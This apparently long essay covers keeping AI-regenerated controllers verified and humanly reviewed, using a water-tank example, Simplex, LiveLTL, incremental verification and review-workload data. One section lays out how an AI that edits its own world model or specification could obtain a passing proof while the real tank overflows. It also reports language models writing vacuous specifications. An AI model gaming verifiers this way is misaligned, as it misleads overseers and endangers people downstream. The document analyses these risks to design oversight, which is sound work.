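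Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The farm's requirement would be "always, if there is a request, then eventually a release". Finkbeiner and colleagues extend this to LiveLTL, which combines the old controller's specification with the new one's. The new specification applies in full from the update onwards. The old specification's "always" rules create no new obligations after the update, but any "eventually" obligations they have already created must still be met. In the tank's case, the farm's request from before the update must still be met, and later requests fall under the new specification.

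The problem has two versions. In a finite-trace update, the new controller has to fit one known history of the old one. In a universal update, it has to fit every history the old controller could have produced, so the operator can install it at any time without knowing which obligations the old controller has yet to meet. For finite-trace updates, Finkbeiner and colleagues construct an obligation monitor, a small program that runs beside the old controller and tracks these obligations.

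Both versions of live synthesis are 2EXPTIME-complete, so their worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specifications, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Ordinary synthesis from LTL is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so the obligations do not put the problem in a harder class. Checking a finished controller for a live update is PSPACE-complete in the length of the specifications, which is a lower class, though still hard. An AI could therefore write the update and leave only the checking to a slower but reliable program, as with certificates.

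Finkbeiner and colleagues tested a prototype on 21 updates between pairs of specifications, taken from robot missions and from a competition for synthesis programs. A universal update existed for 17 of them, including all nine robot missions. The extra computing time was small. The longest case, in which the satellite gains a station, took 17.2 seconds instead of 16.3.

The four failures came from specifications that restrict the new controller too much. One type of arbiter, a program that gives clients access to a shared resource, may grant access only after a request. If the old controller left a request open, the new one has to answer it, but that answer counts as unrequested under the new controller's own specification. In all four cases an update was still possible at some moments, for example in 6 of the 11 states of one obligation monitor and 3 of the 9 states of another, so the operator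 can wait for a suitable moment. These benchmarks are small, and since "eventually" sets no deadline, a correct update could still leave the farm waiting for months.

Other work on controllers that respond to discrete events, such as a request or an alarm, lets engineers write the handover condition themselves. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a 2016 example by Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, who state the condition in LTL and prove that the system can reach a state in which the update may happen. Earlier methods relied on such a state existing. A proof is useful in the tank example because, with a steady inflow of 2 m³ per minute, the old controller holds the water at 4.5 m, and an operator waiting for 3.5 m might wait forever.

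LiveLTL derives the obligations from the old specification, so engineers can't forget one. Engineers who write the condition themselves can, but they can also deliberately cancel an obligation, for instance if the farm's field has flooded since the request.

### Running an unproven controller beside a verified one

A different approach avoids the need for any proof about the new controller. The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, and engineers introduced it to upgrade control systems safely while they run, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

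- A new controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified. It can be a neural network.
- A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified.
- A switching rule, which decides in every control cycle whose command reaches the plant.

The backup's proof comes with a recoverable region, a set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the backup runs. Before each cycle, the switching rule uses the plant model to compute every state that the new controller's command could lead to by the end of the cycle. If all of them lie in the region, the rule sends that command to the plant. Otherwise it sends the backup's command. A plant that starts in the region therefore stays there, whatever the new controller does.

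Suppose the tank's inflow can reach 3 m³ per minute, the backup opens both outlets and removes 3 m³ per minute, and each cycle lasts one minute. The water can't rise while the backup runs, so the recoverable region can be every level up to 4.9 m. With the pump off, the water rises by at most 15 cm per cycle, so the rule allows the new controller any pump speed when the level is below 4.75 m. At 4.8 m, it allows only commands that remove at least 1 m³ per minute. If a faulty release runs the pump backwards and pushes 2 m³ per minute into the tank, the water could rise 25 cm per cycle, so the rule overrides that command above 4.65 m, even if nobody knew about the fault beforehand.

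The same arrangement would have kept the reactor's deviation bounded, however often the two controllers alternated. With controller 1 as the backup and the region defined as every state with V₁ below some limit, the rule would have overridden controller 2 whenever its next command could have taken V₁ over that limit.

The guarantee covers only the specification, and it depends on the accuracy of the plant model and on the backup having been verified. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the existing work for assuming a verified backup and a correct switching rule, since the guarantees disappear without that verification. Verifying even a simple backup can be hard. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no program can compute the exact set of reachable states in every case. Practical tools overestimate this set, which makes the recoverable region smaller than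 necessary.

That reduces performance, because the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. In a small example by Maderbacher and colleagues, a variable x has to stay between −3 and 8, and the new controller is meant to keep it as high as possible. The first proof covers the backup only for x between −1 and 2, so the new controller can't raise x above 2, even though x is allowed to reach 8.

Their method enlarges the region while the system runs. When the new controller first proposes a command that would take x to 4, the software checks whether the backup would be safe from there. It would, so the region extends to 4. From 6, the backup would overshoot 8, so the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. It finds "down, down" and adds this to the backup as a patch. After one more patch, the region extends to 8. If the system's computer is too slow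 for these checks, it can collect the states and verify them later, while the backup runs.

The patches are odd in a design that relies on one simple, trusted controller, because that controller now changes during operation too. Each patch passes a check before use and leaves the proof for the existing region intact, so the safety guarantee still holds. But an engineer's earlier review of the backup's code does not cover patches added since.

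With Simplex, the operator can change the new controller freely, but not the specification or the world model. If the owner lowers the tank's limit to 4 m, the region up to 4.9 m is no longer valid, and someone has to verify a new region for the backup. Water at 4.5 m is outside any such region, so the tank has to drain first. At an inflow of 2 m³ per minute, the two outlets together bring the level down to 4 m in ten minutes, but at the maximum inflow of 3 m³ per minute the level does not fall at all. If the river can bring 3.5 m³ per minute, more than both outlets remove together, the recoverable region is empty, and no controller can be safe until the tank has a larger outlet.

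## Verifying a new controller without starting from scratch

If the tank gets a new controller every night, the verifier has to check a new program each time. Most changes affect only part of the old proof, so it helps to know which part. The table labels the three lines of the tank's proof, in order, "boundary" (where the water starts and where it becomes unsafe), "flow" (the pump keeps up with the river from 4.5 m upwards) and "conclusion" (a level that cannot rise at 4.5 m never passes it).

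| Only this changes | Boundary | Flow | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller: the pump now runs at half speed between 3 m and 4.5 m | Holds | Needs a new check, and passes | Holds |
| World model: the inflow can now reach 3 m³ per minute | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Specification: the limit is now 4 m | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The conclusion holds for any tank, so no change affects it. The flow line needs a new check whenever the program changes, but only for levels of 4.5 m and above.

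If a survey lowers the maximum inflow or the owner raises the limit, all three lines still hold, because the controller has fewer inflows to handle or fewer levels to avoid. But the changes that start a regeneration cycle are usually to bigger floods or stricter limits.

Engineers can save work by reusing parts of the old proof, proving a whole set of controllers safe in advance, or checking each command just before it takes effect.

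### Reusing the old proof

Programmers face the same problem whenever they change verified software. In regression verification, they prove that the new version behaves like the old one wherever the old proof relies on that behavior. For the tank, it would be enough to show that both programs command full speed from 4.5 m upwards.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to larger systems. If a component still meets its contract with the rest of the system, only that component needs new evidence, but a change at the boundary between components may invalidate several claims elsewhere. Suppose the AI rewrites the routine that reads the tank's level sensor. If the routine still reports the current level to within a centimetre, nothing else needs checking. If it now reports the average of the last ten minutes, the flow line is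 in doubt, because the pump may start too late.

Reusing earlier verification work is harder for neural networks. An edit to a program usually affects a small part of it, as Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), but retraining a network typically changes weights across one or many layers. What can still be reused depends on how the verifier handles the network. A common kind of network consists of units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. If it were known which units had positive inputs, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula.

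The verifier first calculates a cautious bound on the output for all inputs at once. If that bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks one unit, treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases, and calculates a tighter bound for each. The cases form a tree, which in the worst case has 2ⁿ leaves for a network of n units.

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that reuses the tree from the old network's proof to check the new network. In their worked example, the old proof took nine calculations. Checking a slightly altered network from scratch would also take nine, but starting from the five ends of the old tree takes five, and removing splits that had helped little reduces that to three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The largest speedup was 43 times.

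IVAN reuses only the search plan from the old proof and recalculates the bounds for the new network, so an outdated plan can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

Reusing conclusions is riskier. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has already ruled out. They prove that these combinations remain impossible in a later question about the same network if that question covers no additional inputs or forbidden outputs. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

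The condition excludes many of the changes that matter most in regeneration. Suppose a neural network controls the tank, and the verifier has shown that it commands full speed at every level from 4.5 m to 5 m. The stored conclusions help verify levels from 4.6 m to 5 m, but they don't help when the owner lowers the limit to 4 m, because the verifier must then examine levels from 3.5 m, which the old proof did not cover.

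The work of verifying failed candidates can also be reused, which matters because the AI usually submits several drafts. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that first returns to the part of the search tree where it found the old network's counterexample. In one example, it finds a new counterexample there after a single step. The paper reports that the gain depends on how large the modification is. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as a technique for networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. A language model that writes a completely different program each time would gain little from it.

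For controllers with certificates, speeding up the check may save little time. Arya and colleagues' system took 2.7 seconds to re-verify a stored rule list and 808 seconds to generate a new one, so a check 2.4 times as fast would save less than two seconds. The search takes most of the time, and the old certificate can shorten it by serving as a first guess, as the tank's certificate could when the limit fell to 4 m. Ammann wants the ARIA programme's infrastructure to store certificates alongside the world models they certify, retrieve counterexamples when certificates fail, and use both in the next search.

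If a full check takes seconds, the verifier might as well repeat it for every release. It then relies on nothing from earlier releases except the world model and the specification.

### Proving a whole set of controllers in advance

The tank's flow line depends only on what the program does from 4.5 m upwards. One proof therefore covers every program that runs the pump at full speed there, including programs that nobody has written yet. Such a set is a verified envelope. The operator can replace one member with another at any moment, because they all keep the water at or below the same level. An AI could install a new member every second. It could even set the pump speed directly, as long as one fixed line of code commands full speed from 4.5 m upwards. (Some regulators similarly approve a range of future changes in advance.)

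Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) combines such a proof with a learning program. The proof covers a controller that leaves some choices open, such as whether a car accelerates or coasts, and the program learns which permitted command works best. Software derives two monitors from the proof. One checks whether the proof permits a proposed command, and the other checks whether the car's last movement matched the equations of motion that the proof assumes. If those equations describe the world correctly, the program stays safe during and after training.

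Once a movement fails to match the equations, the learner may try any command. In the experiments, rewarding it for steering back towards situations the model describes reduced the number of unsafe states but did not guarantee safety. On the tank, the learner would get this freedom at the worst time, with a worn pump and the water rising past 4.5 m.

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learner that starts with several candidate models, each with its own proved controller. At every step the learner may use only commands that are safe under all the remaining models. When an observation contradicts a model, the learner drops that model, which may make more commands available.

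The tank might have three candidates:

| Model | Largest inflow (m³ per minute) | Pump capacity (m³ per minute) | Needed from 4.5 m upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 2 | Pump at full speed |
| Flood | 3 | 2 | Pump at full speed, second outlet fully open |
| Worn pump | 2 | 1 | Pump at full speed, second outlet fully open |

Suppose the water is at 3 m and rises 2.5 cm per minute with the pump at full speed and the second outlet shut. This rules out the normal model, but either of the other two could be true. Opening the second outlet at 4.5 m is safe in both cases, so nobody has to decide whether the river or the pump is the cause. In the earlier example, somebody had to make that decision, and the wrong choice left the tank unsafe.

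This wastes water, possibly permanently. If the level instead falls 7.5 cm per minute, the pump cannot be worn, because a worn pump removes only 1 m³ per minute and the tank is losing 1.5 m³. The flood model remains possible, because a low river today does not rule out an inflow of 3 m³ per minute later, so the second outlet must still open at 4.5 m. One version of the method deliberately chooses safe commands that could show a model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually eliminates every wrong model if such a command is available in every state, but no command can rule out the flood model while the river is low.

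Their safety theorem also requires that one of the candidate models be accurate. If a flood arrives while the pump is worn, none of them is accurate. The river brings in 3 m³ per minute, the two outlets remove 2, and the observed rise soon contradicts every candidate. With no models left, the rule no longer forbids any command, so the engineers need another plan for that case.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor scaled the effect of acceleration. Across 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than their 2018 method. This is good evidence that the method works when the true model is in the set, as it was here by design.

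Fulton and Platzer generated the candidate models with edits that change the equations, the controller and the proof together. One edit replaces a symbol for a car's braking force with a measured value in both the model and the proof. Another lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle and widens the clearance to match. These edits reuse the existing proof when the world model changes. Fulton and Platzer say the edits are easiest to make at design time because of the computation involved.

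Some researchers put the AI itself inside the envelope. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) assume nothing about how the AI behaves. They verify an agentic framework, the ordinary software that carries out a language model's requests to read files or use tools. They represent the AI in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, as a procedure that may return any value of a fixed type. The verifier must then prove that the framework obeys its policy whatever value the procedure returns.

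They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface with four types of action. The policy allows the AI to read only inside one folder, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The proof covers every possible request, so it remains valid if the AI is replaced with a more capable one.

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the framework, so Moon and Varshney recommend isolating the computer as well. It also depends on a narrow interface. The verifier has a small problem to solve if the AI can only choose a pump speed, but it can prove almost nothing if the AI can run any program on the pump's computer. The experiment consisted of four runs on two small programs, with no physical plant. For the tank, the same technique could prove that the fixed line of code commands full speed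 at 4.5 m and above, but engineers would still need the world model to show that full speed is enough.

With an envelope, the verifier finishes before the plant starts, so it can take as long as it needs. While the plant runs, the AI can read every measurement and choose every command below 4.5 m without approval, so it is in the control loop by all three tests. The operator gives up some performance because the proof has to hold for the worst program in the envelope. The envelope is also valid only for its world model and specification. If the river can bring 3 m³ per minute, for example, every program in the tank's envelope that uses only the pump becomes unsafe.

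### Checking each planned motion on the road

A car cannot rely on a single envelope of this kind, because its surroundings keep changing. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that no two traffic situations are alike and that even grouping similar ones would leave too many to verify. They therefore verify each planned motion while the car is driving.

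The aim is what Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call legal safety. The car must never cause an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In each cycle, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The planner proposes a motion.
2. The verifier calculates everywhere that other road users could legally be during that motion, and checks that the car stays clear.
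3. The verifier looks for a fail-safe motion that would take the car from the end of the first stretch to a safe state, such as a stop.
4. If both steps succeed, the car drives the first stretch and stores the new fail-safe motion. Otherwise it carries out the one it stored in the previous cycle.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a stationary queue 40 m ahead. It needs 22.5 m to stop. The planner, which has not detected the queue, proposes continuing at the same speed. Driving for one more second and then braking would take 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 m, so the verifier accepts the first second and stores the braking manoeuvre. A second later the queue is 25 m away and the planner proposes the same thing. This would again take 37.5 m, so the verifier rejects the plan, and the car carries out the stored braking manoeuvre and stops 2.5 m short of the queue.

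The stored manoeuvre makes the method safe because, if a check fails or takes too long, the car still has a manoeuvre that the verifier has already approved. Simplex relies on a single backup controller in the same way, but the car needs a new fallback manoeuvre in each cycle.

Pek and colleagues tested the method in critical urban scenarios. The car carried out only safe motions, even with a planner that did not take other traffic into account, which is strong support for separating the planner from the verifier. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the researchers' university, TUM in Munich, simulations showed no loss of driving performance, and the car came to a safe stop in emergencies. The results are weaker evidence about perception, because the verifier cannot protect the car from the queue if the queue is missing from its input. The guarantee also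 does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

The planner meets all three tests for being in the control loop, yet the car never carries out an unverified motion. A system can therefore be in the loop and still have its actions verified. The method leaves less time for checking. The verifier has to finish within each cycle, and no engineer can read a motion before the car drives it. In advance, people can study only the verifier, the traffic rules it assumes and the model of the car, but these stay the same from one motion to the next.

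Opening both of the tank's outlets could serve as the fail-safe in every cycle, so the method would reduce to the Simplex rule with an AI as the new controller. Nobody would need to regenerate that controller until the world model or the specification changed.

### Assurance renewal

A reused proof can go out of date even if its text stays the same. Suppose a technician replaces the tank's level sensor, and the new one reads 60 cm too low. The controller still switches the pump to full speed when the sensor reads 4.5 m, but the water is then at 5.1 m. The program, certificate and specification have not changed, so the verifier accepts them again.

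*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that learn. Updating the statistics that scale a robot's actions shifts the coordinates in which the robot works, so engineers have to recheck any safety bound set in the old coordinates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other changes that can invalidate a safety claim without an obvious failure, including new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a change to the network and new users.

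*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for determining whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. The paper separates renewal from adaptation because a system may adapt successfully and still lose its safety guarantee. Renewal means identifying which certificates, safety margins, timing bounds and tests a change invalidates, and repeating those. For example, a new model of the plant's dynamics can invalidate a safety filter's margins, and new software can invalidate a timing bound. The paper reports little direct evidence about automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems, so the term describes a goal more than an established method.

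*R-BED* (2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register, which records for each piece of evidence the claim it supports, the test's configuration, conditions and date, and the components the evidence depends on. When a component changes, the register determines whether to record the change, ask a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or repeat the test. Each entry also has a review date. For the tank, the proof's entry would list the inflow limit, the pump's capacity and the sensor's calibration, so replacing the sensor would mark the proof as out of date.

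This works only if somebody listed the sensor. Engineers tend to record the assumptions they know they are making, and the tank's three lines do not mention a sensor. The review date helps with undeclared dependencies because it requires another look even if the register shows no change. An independent measurement, such as reading the water level from a mark on the wall, also helps.

An assumption can also become empty. Moon and Varshney had language models write formal specifications from a template, and in one version the models had access to the program's code. When the template had no place for the program's sensitive action, the models in that version left the matching field blank. The safety condition applied to every entry in the field, so with no entries it was automatically true. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and the proof succeeded. Similarly,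 if a controller's second sensor is removed, a rule that none of that sensor's readings may exceed 5 m becomes automatically true.

Comparing each release only with the one before can hide gradual decline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern for systems that keep changing, which relies partly on evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one. If the tank's owner tolerates a peak level 1 cm higher than the previous release's, 50 releases can raise the peak from 4.5 m to 5 m without any release failing the comparison. Checking every release against the original limit prevents this.

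If the evidence is statistical, the cumulative risk grows with each release. The earlier formula for the yearly risk assumed that releases fail independently. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) avoids that assumption by using the union bound: the chance of a violation in at least one round is no more than the sum of the chances in each round. But the bound for each round still has to account for later updates depending on earlier results. If the AI has revised its controllers against the same 1,000 test storms every night, passing them again is much weaker evidence than passing 1,000 new ones.

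Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing an update offline on a fixed set of normal and extreme cases, then running it alongside the existing system without giving it full authority. If the results worsen, the operator can return to the previous version, restrict where the system may operate or ask a person to review it. For the tank, the new program could calculate pump speeds for a week while the old one keeps running the pump. The trial would show how the new program behaves with real readings, but a sensor that reads 60 cm too low would give both programs the same wrong reading.

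## What people can review when controllers keep changing

People can catch errors that the regeneration cycle misses, but only if they look in the right place. An engineer could read the tank's old and new programs line by line without finding the faulty level sensor, but would find it by glancing at the mark on the wall. In each release, people can review the controller, the proof, the world model and the specification.

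### What the proof leaves for people to check

Once the verifier has covered every inflow in the world model, an engineer gains almost nothing by reading the proof or looking for inflows that would make the program fail. But the verifier can't establish that the river stays within the model's limit, that the pump delivers its rated 2 m³ per minute, or that 5 m is the right limit for the water. These questions about the world model and the specification are now the engineer's main ones.

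In the ARIA programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann draws the same conclusion and wants the programme to build tools for the reviewers. Auditing tools would show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Elicitation tools would help people put requirements into words, including ones they know only from experience. For the tank, an auditing tool might calculate the smallest inflow at which the proof fails, so a hydrologist only has to judge whether the river will ever reach it. An elicitation tool might ask the owner whether it matters if the water stands at 4.9 m every night.

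The controller is still worth reading, because the specification covers only the water level. A program that switches the pump on and off every second could pass the verifier and still wear out the pump in a month. Somebody also has to check that the proof is about the program on the pump's computer. The thesis treats this as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations, because a recipient that did not do the verification needs a good reason to believe that it covers this system.

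For the tank, the shift gives the reviewer much less to check, because the model and the specification fit in a few lines. But a detailed model of a chemical plant can be far longer than its controller, and an expert may well find the controller easier to judge.

### Why ARIA moved from gatekeepers to tools

The thesis also changed the programme's purpose. The original 2024 version set out to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, a funding call from ARIA (2025) still described building "gatekeeper" AI to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

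By November 2025, the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop the machine learning, and moved its £18 million to the verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without the programme's help. The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million. According to the page for Ammann's programme, the earlier plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had proved wrong. International agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, according to the thesis.

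None of these reasons is a technical failure of verified controllers. The thesis still lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications and still describes a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup. But while nothing from the AI can reach the plant without passing a gatekeeper, a set of tools helps people check what the AI has written only if they decide to use it and have the time.

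### New facts and new decisions

A reviewer checks different things when conditions change than when requirements change. If the river rises, the reviewer has to check whether the new figure in the world model is true, which a river gauge can eventually show. If the owner lowers the limit to 4 m because somebody has built a house below the tank, no gauge can show that 4 m is correct, so the reviewer has to ask who chose it and whether they had the right to.

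Some figures combine a factual estimate with a decision about risk. Suppose a hydrologist estimates that the river exceeds 3 m³ per minute once in 50 years and 3.5 once in a thousand. Better data could correct those estimates, but choosing which one to use as the largest inflow means deciding how much risk the people in the house should bear. An engineer could easily mistake the chosen figure for a measurement and approve it, because it sits in the world model next to the pump's capacity.

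Ammann's thesis acknowledges that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk. To make those choices legitimate for the people they affect, it proposes research on ways for different groups to deliberate about safety specifications, and on bargaining methods that combine their preferences when nobody knows those preferences exactly. Such deliberation is hard to fit into a cycle that finishes in a night, because the people below the tank can reasonably discuss the limit every few years but not every evening.

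### An AI that writes both the limit and the controller

Suppose the river can now bring 3.5 m³ per minute for up to an hour. These floods come days apart, and the inflow between them never exceeds 2 m³ per minute. Both outlets together remove 3 m³ per minute, so at the peak of a flood the level rises 2.5 cm per minute, or 1.5 m in an hour. The tank can absorb this if the water is below 3.5 m when the flood begins. A controller that runs the pump at full speed from 3.4 m upwards, and opens the second outlet as soon as the flood starts, would pass the verifier. But the tank would hold up to 22 m³ less water in reserve than it does with the threshold at 4.5 m, and the owner would like to keep that water.

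If the AI may edit the world model and the specification as well as the controller, it can keep the threshold at 4.5 m and obtain a valid proof in at least three ways:

- It can shorten the longest flood in the model from 60 minutes to 15. The level then rises by at most 37.5 cm and stays below 4.9 m.
- It can raise the limit from 5 m to 6.1 m, because an hour's flood lifts the water to 6 m.
- It can replace "below 5 m at all times" with "below 5 m on at least 99 per cent of days". If long floods come three times a year, the controller meets this.

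The verifier correctly accepts all three, but the real tank overflows in the first long flood. Any reviewer would notice a limit of 6.1 m for a tank that overflows at 5 m, but the other two edits look like routine maintenance.

If the AI chooses the controller, the specification and the world model, a pass shows only that the three are consistent with each other, which is no evidence about the real tank. Any controller meets the specification in some world model. Even one that never switches the pump on passes if the model has no water in the river. If the owner has fixed the specification and a hydrologist has fixed the world model, a pass is informative, because the AI had to fit its controller to something it did not choose.

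The AI can still help with the model. A proof still holds when the task gets easier, so a simple fixed program could accept any edit that makes the AI's task harder, such as a larger inflow, a weaker pump or a lower limit, and send every other edit to a person. If an edit that makes the task harder is mistaken, it wastes water or leaves the AI unable to find a controller, but it cannot cause an overflow that the old model would have prevented. In general, the program must check that the new model allows everything the old one allowed. For the tank, that means comparing a few numbers, but for a plant with complicated equations it can be a hard problem.

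| | Who could decide | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The verifier, and an engineer for anything outside the specification | A counterexample or a trial run |
| Proof | The verifier | A second, independent verifier |
| World model | A hydrologist for the river, a maintenance engineer for the pump | Measurements |
| Specification | The owner, together with the people below the tank | Negotiation or law, but no measurement |

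Organisations that manage software already separate authority in a similar way. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a long-running research programme on software delivery, describes a common regulatory requirement called segregation of duties, under which someone other than the author must approve each change so that no individual controls the whole process. In the regeneration cycle the AI is the author, so it should not have final approval over the model or the specification. It should not have final approval over the verifier either, because whoever can alter the verifier can make it accept anything.

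### Counting the reviewers

People with clear authority still need time to use it. If a plant gets n releases a day, each review takes h hours, and a reviewer has c hours a day, the plant needs n·h/c reviewers. An engineer who has 1,600 hours a year for reviews has about 4.4 hours per calendar day. The table gives the yearly work for one tank with two kinds of review. One is the half-hour check from the earlier timing example, and the other is a full working day in which the engineer reads the program, model and specification and compares them with recent data.

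| Releases | Half-hour review | Eight-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Daily | 183 hours (0.1 engineers) | 2,920 hours (1.8 engineers) |
| Hourly | 4,380 hours (2.7 engineers) | 70,080 hours (44 engineers) |

A water company with 100 tanks would need about 270 engineers to spend even half an hour reviewing each hourly release. Money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because reviews also take time. An hourly controller that waits for an eight-hour review goes into service with data that are at least eight hours old. If it doesn't wait, the AI will have replaced it at least seven times by the time the engineer finishes reading it.

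People would spend much less time on review if they checked only changes to the model and the specification. If the AI rewrites the program every hour, but only one release in a hundred includes a new model or limit, they would do about 88 full reviews a year. That would take 700 hours, less than half of one engineer's time.

### How careful reviewers are when the queue grows

The arithmetic depends on the hundredth review being as good as the first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technical head asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague has reviewed them. By the end of that period, the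 average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

The number of reviewers grew much less than the number of changes, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

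Quality did not visibly suffer. The company merged 85 per cent of changes at the end, compared with 91 per cent before, and the share it later reverted fell slightly. The lost comments may not have been catching much, or reverts may be a poor measure of what review catches. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss unnoticed defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that a rising volume of changes dilutes the share of reverts. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but "cannot rule out quality costs".

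For a tank, the study by He and colleagues is good evidence that human attention does not grow with the review queue, but much weaker evidence that this is harmless. An overflow is irreversible, while a software company can undo a bad change within minutes of a complaint. The study looked for follow-up bug fixes within 14 days of each AI-written change, and a controller that fails only in a spring flood would easily pass that test.

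Anthropic has tested how well people review commands from Claude Code, its AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent used to ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

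Anthropic published the data to justify replacing the requests with that classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The drop within a session is harder to attribute to these artificial conditions, because they were the same for all the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the tank.

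According to the company's figures, users reject 3 per cent of single commands but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Many of those users probably just wanted something different, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they caught errors. The difference is still encouraging, because it suggests that people engage when they get a few proposals, put in terms of what they want. A proposal to allow an overflow on three days a year is more like one of these plans than a single command.

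Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reviews some of the evidence. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in 2026, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Future reviewers who have never written a controller for the tank will therefore find it harder to judge the AI's. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it.

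Companies also have long experience with change-approval boards, which are committees outside the team that wrote a change. According to DORA's guidance, research found no evidence that these formal outside reviews reduce failures. The reviews slow delivery, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. The underlying data can show only correlations, because they come from surveys of more than 31,000 professionals over six years (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*). DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which may explain some of the correlation between boards and failures.

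Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how financial firms managed technology changes in 2019. The boards that reviewed proposed changes approved over 90 per cent of the major ones, and some boards had not rejected any, according to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that 1.6 per cent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 per cent of major ones. The rate for emergency changes was slightly lower than average, at 1.5 per cent, and the regulator thought firms might have been more alert to the risk. This is mildly reassuring for cases where somebody has to approve a new controller in a hurry.

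Oversight can still help. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found that effective change management was associated with better availability, while sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not.

### Four ways to use a reviewer's time

**Approving every release.** Approval before installation is the only one of these arrangements that lets a person stop any bad controller before it runs the pump. It also removes the AI's authority, as defined in the three tests for being in the control loop. For a tank with a monthly release, full reviews take 96 hours a year, and it would be careless to do anything else. When releases are more frequent, approval can be worse than no review, because other people rely on the signature on each release even if the engineer has stopped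 reading them. An owner can test for this as Anthropic did, by occasionally putting a harmless copy of a bad release in the queue, such as one whose model allows only 15-minute floods, and counting how often the engineer refuses it.

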